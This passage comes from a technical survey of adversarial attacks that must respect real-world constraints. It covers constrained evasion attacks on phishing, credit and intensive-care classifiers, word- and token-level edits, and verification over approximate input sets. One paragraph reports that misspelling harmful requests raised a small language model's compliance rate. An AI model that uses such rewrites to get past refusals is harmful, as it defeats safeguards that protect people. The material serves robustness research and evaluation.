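For security systems, the same reachable changes are a weakness, because a fraudster who can alter a record to get past a detector has in effect found recourse. But the altered record must describe something that could exist to work in practice. For example, a web page cannot have links that are 100% empty and 20% external.

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) covers four kinds of constraint: features that cannot change, limits on values, types such as whole numbers or categories, and relations between features. Its gradient attack, CAPGD, adds a penalty for breaking these constraints and repairs some violations after each step. For example, if one feature must equal the sum of two others, the attack recalculates the sum. The full attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first, then uses a slower search that combines and mutates candidate inputs where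 CAPGD fails.

The table shows results for five networks on each dataset. The researchers attacked only inputs from the class that an attacker would want to escape, such as phishing addresses or refused loans. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) gives the numbers of relations between features.

| Task | Relations | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 14 | 92.5–94.4% | 8.9–58.0% |
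| Credit scoring | 9 | 66.4–69.5% | 0.0–53.6% |
| Survival in intensive care | 31 | 72.3–79.7% | 5.3–63.8% |
| Hijacked computers | 360 | 95.1–97.8% | 0.0–95.3% |

Having many constraints did not always protect a network. With 360 relations, two of the five networks lost no accuracy to CAA, but another dropped from 96.1% to 0.0%. Two more fell to zero when the slower search ran for ten times as many iterations.

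Weak attacks can make constraints seem more protective than they are. On one phishing-detection network, CAPGD reduced accuracy from 93.6% to 10.9%, while an earlier attack that also took the constraints into account reduced it only to 91.9%.

In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of constraints more directly. They extracted rules automatically from a table of phishing sites and counted how many attacked records both fooled the network and obeyed every rule.

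| Attack | Attack ignores the extracted rules | Attack uses the extracted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 3.3% | 67.1% |
| CaFA | 77.7% | 87.6% |

The rules excluded almost all examples from an ordinary attack that ignored them, but lowered CaFA's success rate by at most 12.4 percentage points. Earlier researchers had reached a success rate of only 60.0% under such rules and concluded that constraints make models considerably more robust. CaFA's higher success rates suggest that much of this apparent robustness came from weak attacks.

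Extracted rules only approximate the real ones. In a test on bank marketing records, rules of the kind used in this table detected only 7.9% of the records that the researchers had deliberately made impossible. Another kind of rule detected 75.1% of them but also rejected 11.7% of genuine records.

Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore also tried to modify 11 real phishing pages by hand, making the changes that the attacks proposed. At best, they could alter about 55% of the pages to escape detection. Extracted rules did not improve on the result CaFA achieved by changing few features. The original page already obeys every real rule, so changing fewer features gives an attack fewer chances to break one.

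### Words and tokens

Replacing words from fixed lists works like editing coordinates within a box. In "The film was dull", suppose "film" may become "movie" or "picture", and "dull" may become "boring", "slow" or "tedious". Including the original words, there are three options for "film" and four for "dull", so there are 12 possible sentences. Replacing one word at a time, in either order, can reach all of them. If only one word may be replaced, five changed sentences are possible.

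Each dimension here is a position in the sentence with a finite set of words. Replacing one word changes a whole row of numbers in the embedding at once. The allowed sentences also no longer form a box if the choice of one word depends on another. For example, turning "a car" into "an automobile" requires two replacements, and making only one produces "an car" or "a automobile".

Editing individual tokens can also produce a sequence that does not result from encoding any text. Suppose a vocabulary contains the tokens "a", "b", "c" and "ab", and the encoding procedure always merges "a" followed by "b" into "ab". Replacing "c" with "b" in the sequence "a", "c" gives "a", "b". This sequence decodes to the text "ab", but encoding that text gives the single token "ab". Someone who can only type text therefore cannot submit the two-token sequence, although a program that sends tokens directly can.

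Typing also produces changes that no single-token edit can make. For example, changing "ac" to "ab" replaces one character but reduces the sequence from two tokens to one.

Researchers can instead define the permitted edits as ways to rewrite a prompt. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues measured how often small language models complied with harmful requests. OLMo 2 7B complied with 22.7% of the original requests and Llama 3.1 8B with 27.7%. When the requests contained misspellings, OLMo complied with 54.4% and Llama with 25.8%, so which model seemed safer depended on the permitted edits.

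### What a check over the surrounding box proves

Verifiers usually work with boxes, so one approach is to ignore the links between features and check a box that contains every reachable input. If no input in the box changes the model's answer, no reachable input does either. But an input in the box that changes the answer may be unreachable, such as an adversarial image with pixel values that an 8-bit file can't store.

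Suppose a classifier's two inputs are shares that must add up to 1, and its margin is 1.5 minus their sum. Every valid input has a margin of 0.5, so the classifier's answer never changes. But if each share can range independently from 0 to 1, the margin falls to −0.5 at (1, 1). A complete verifier would report this invalid input as a counterexample, making the classifier seem less robust than it is.

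In recourse, the person wants the answer to change, so the error has the opposite effect. An auditor who relied on the same kind of check could promise an approval that nobody can obtain.

| Result over the box | Robustness | Recourse |
|---|---|---|
| No input changes the answer | Proved | Proved absent |
| Some input changes the answer | Undecided | Undecided |

To settle an undecided case, a program can test whether the counterexample is reachable. Kothari and colleagues describe a test that uses the same rules as their search. If the counterexample fails the test, another one may still pass, so the program has to continue the search or include the rules in the verification problem. A mixed-integer solver can include linear rules directly.

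The proof also depends on choosing a large enough box. If an auditor fixes a person's age because nobody can choose it, but lets the years of account history increase, the box excludes the records the person will reach, in which both numbers are higher. A proof over that box would not cover those records.

A proof that holds for every record in an enlarged reachable set also holds for the records that are actually reachable, but an estimate based on random samples from the enlarged set can mislead. Suppose 10 of 100 reachable records escape a detector, or 10%. If a simplified set of rules adds 900 unreachable records that do not escape, the share falls to 1%, and an auditor who regards anything below 5% as safe would miss the problem.

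This may explain Cheon, Stewart and colleagues' result for a model that detects automated Twitter accounts. They counted a prediction as open to manipulation if at least 5% of sampled changes could alter it. They found no such predictions when they used a convex approximation of the reachable set, but when they used the exact rules, they found that 57.1% of the same model's predictions were open to manipulation.
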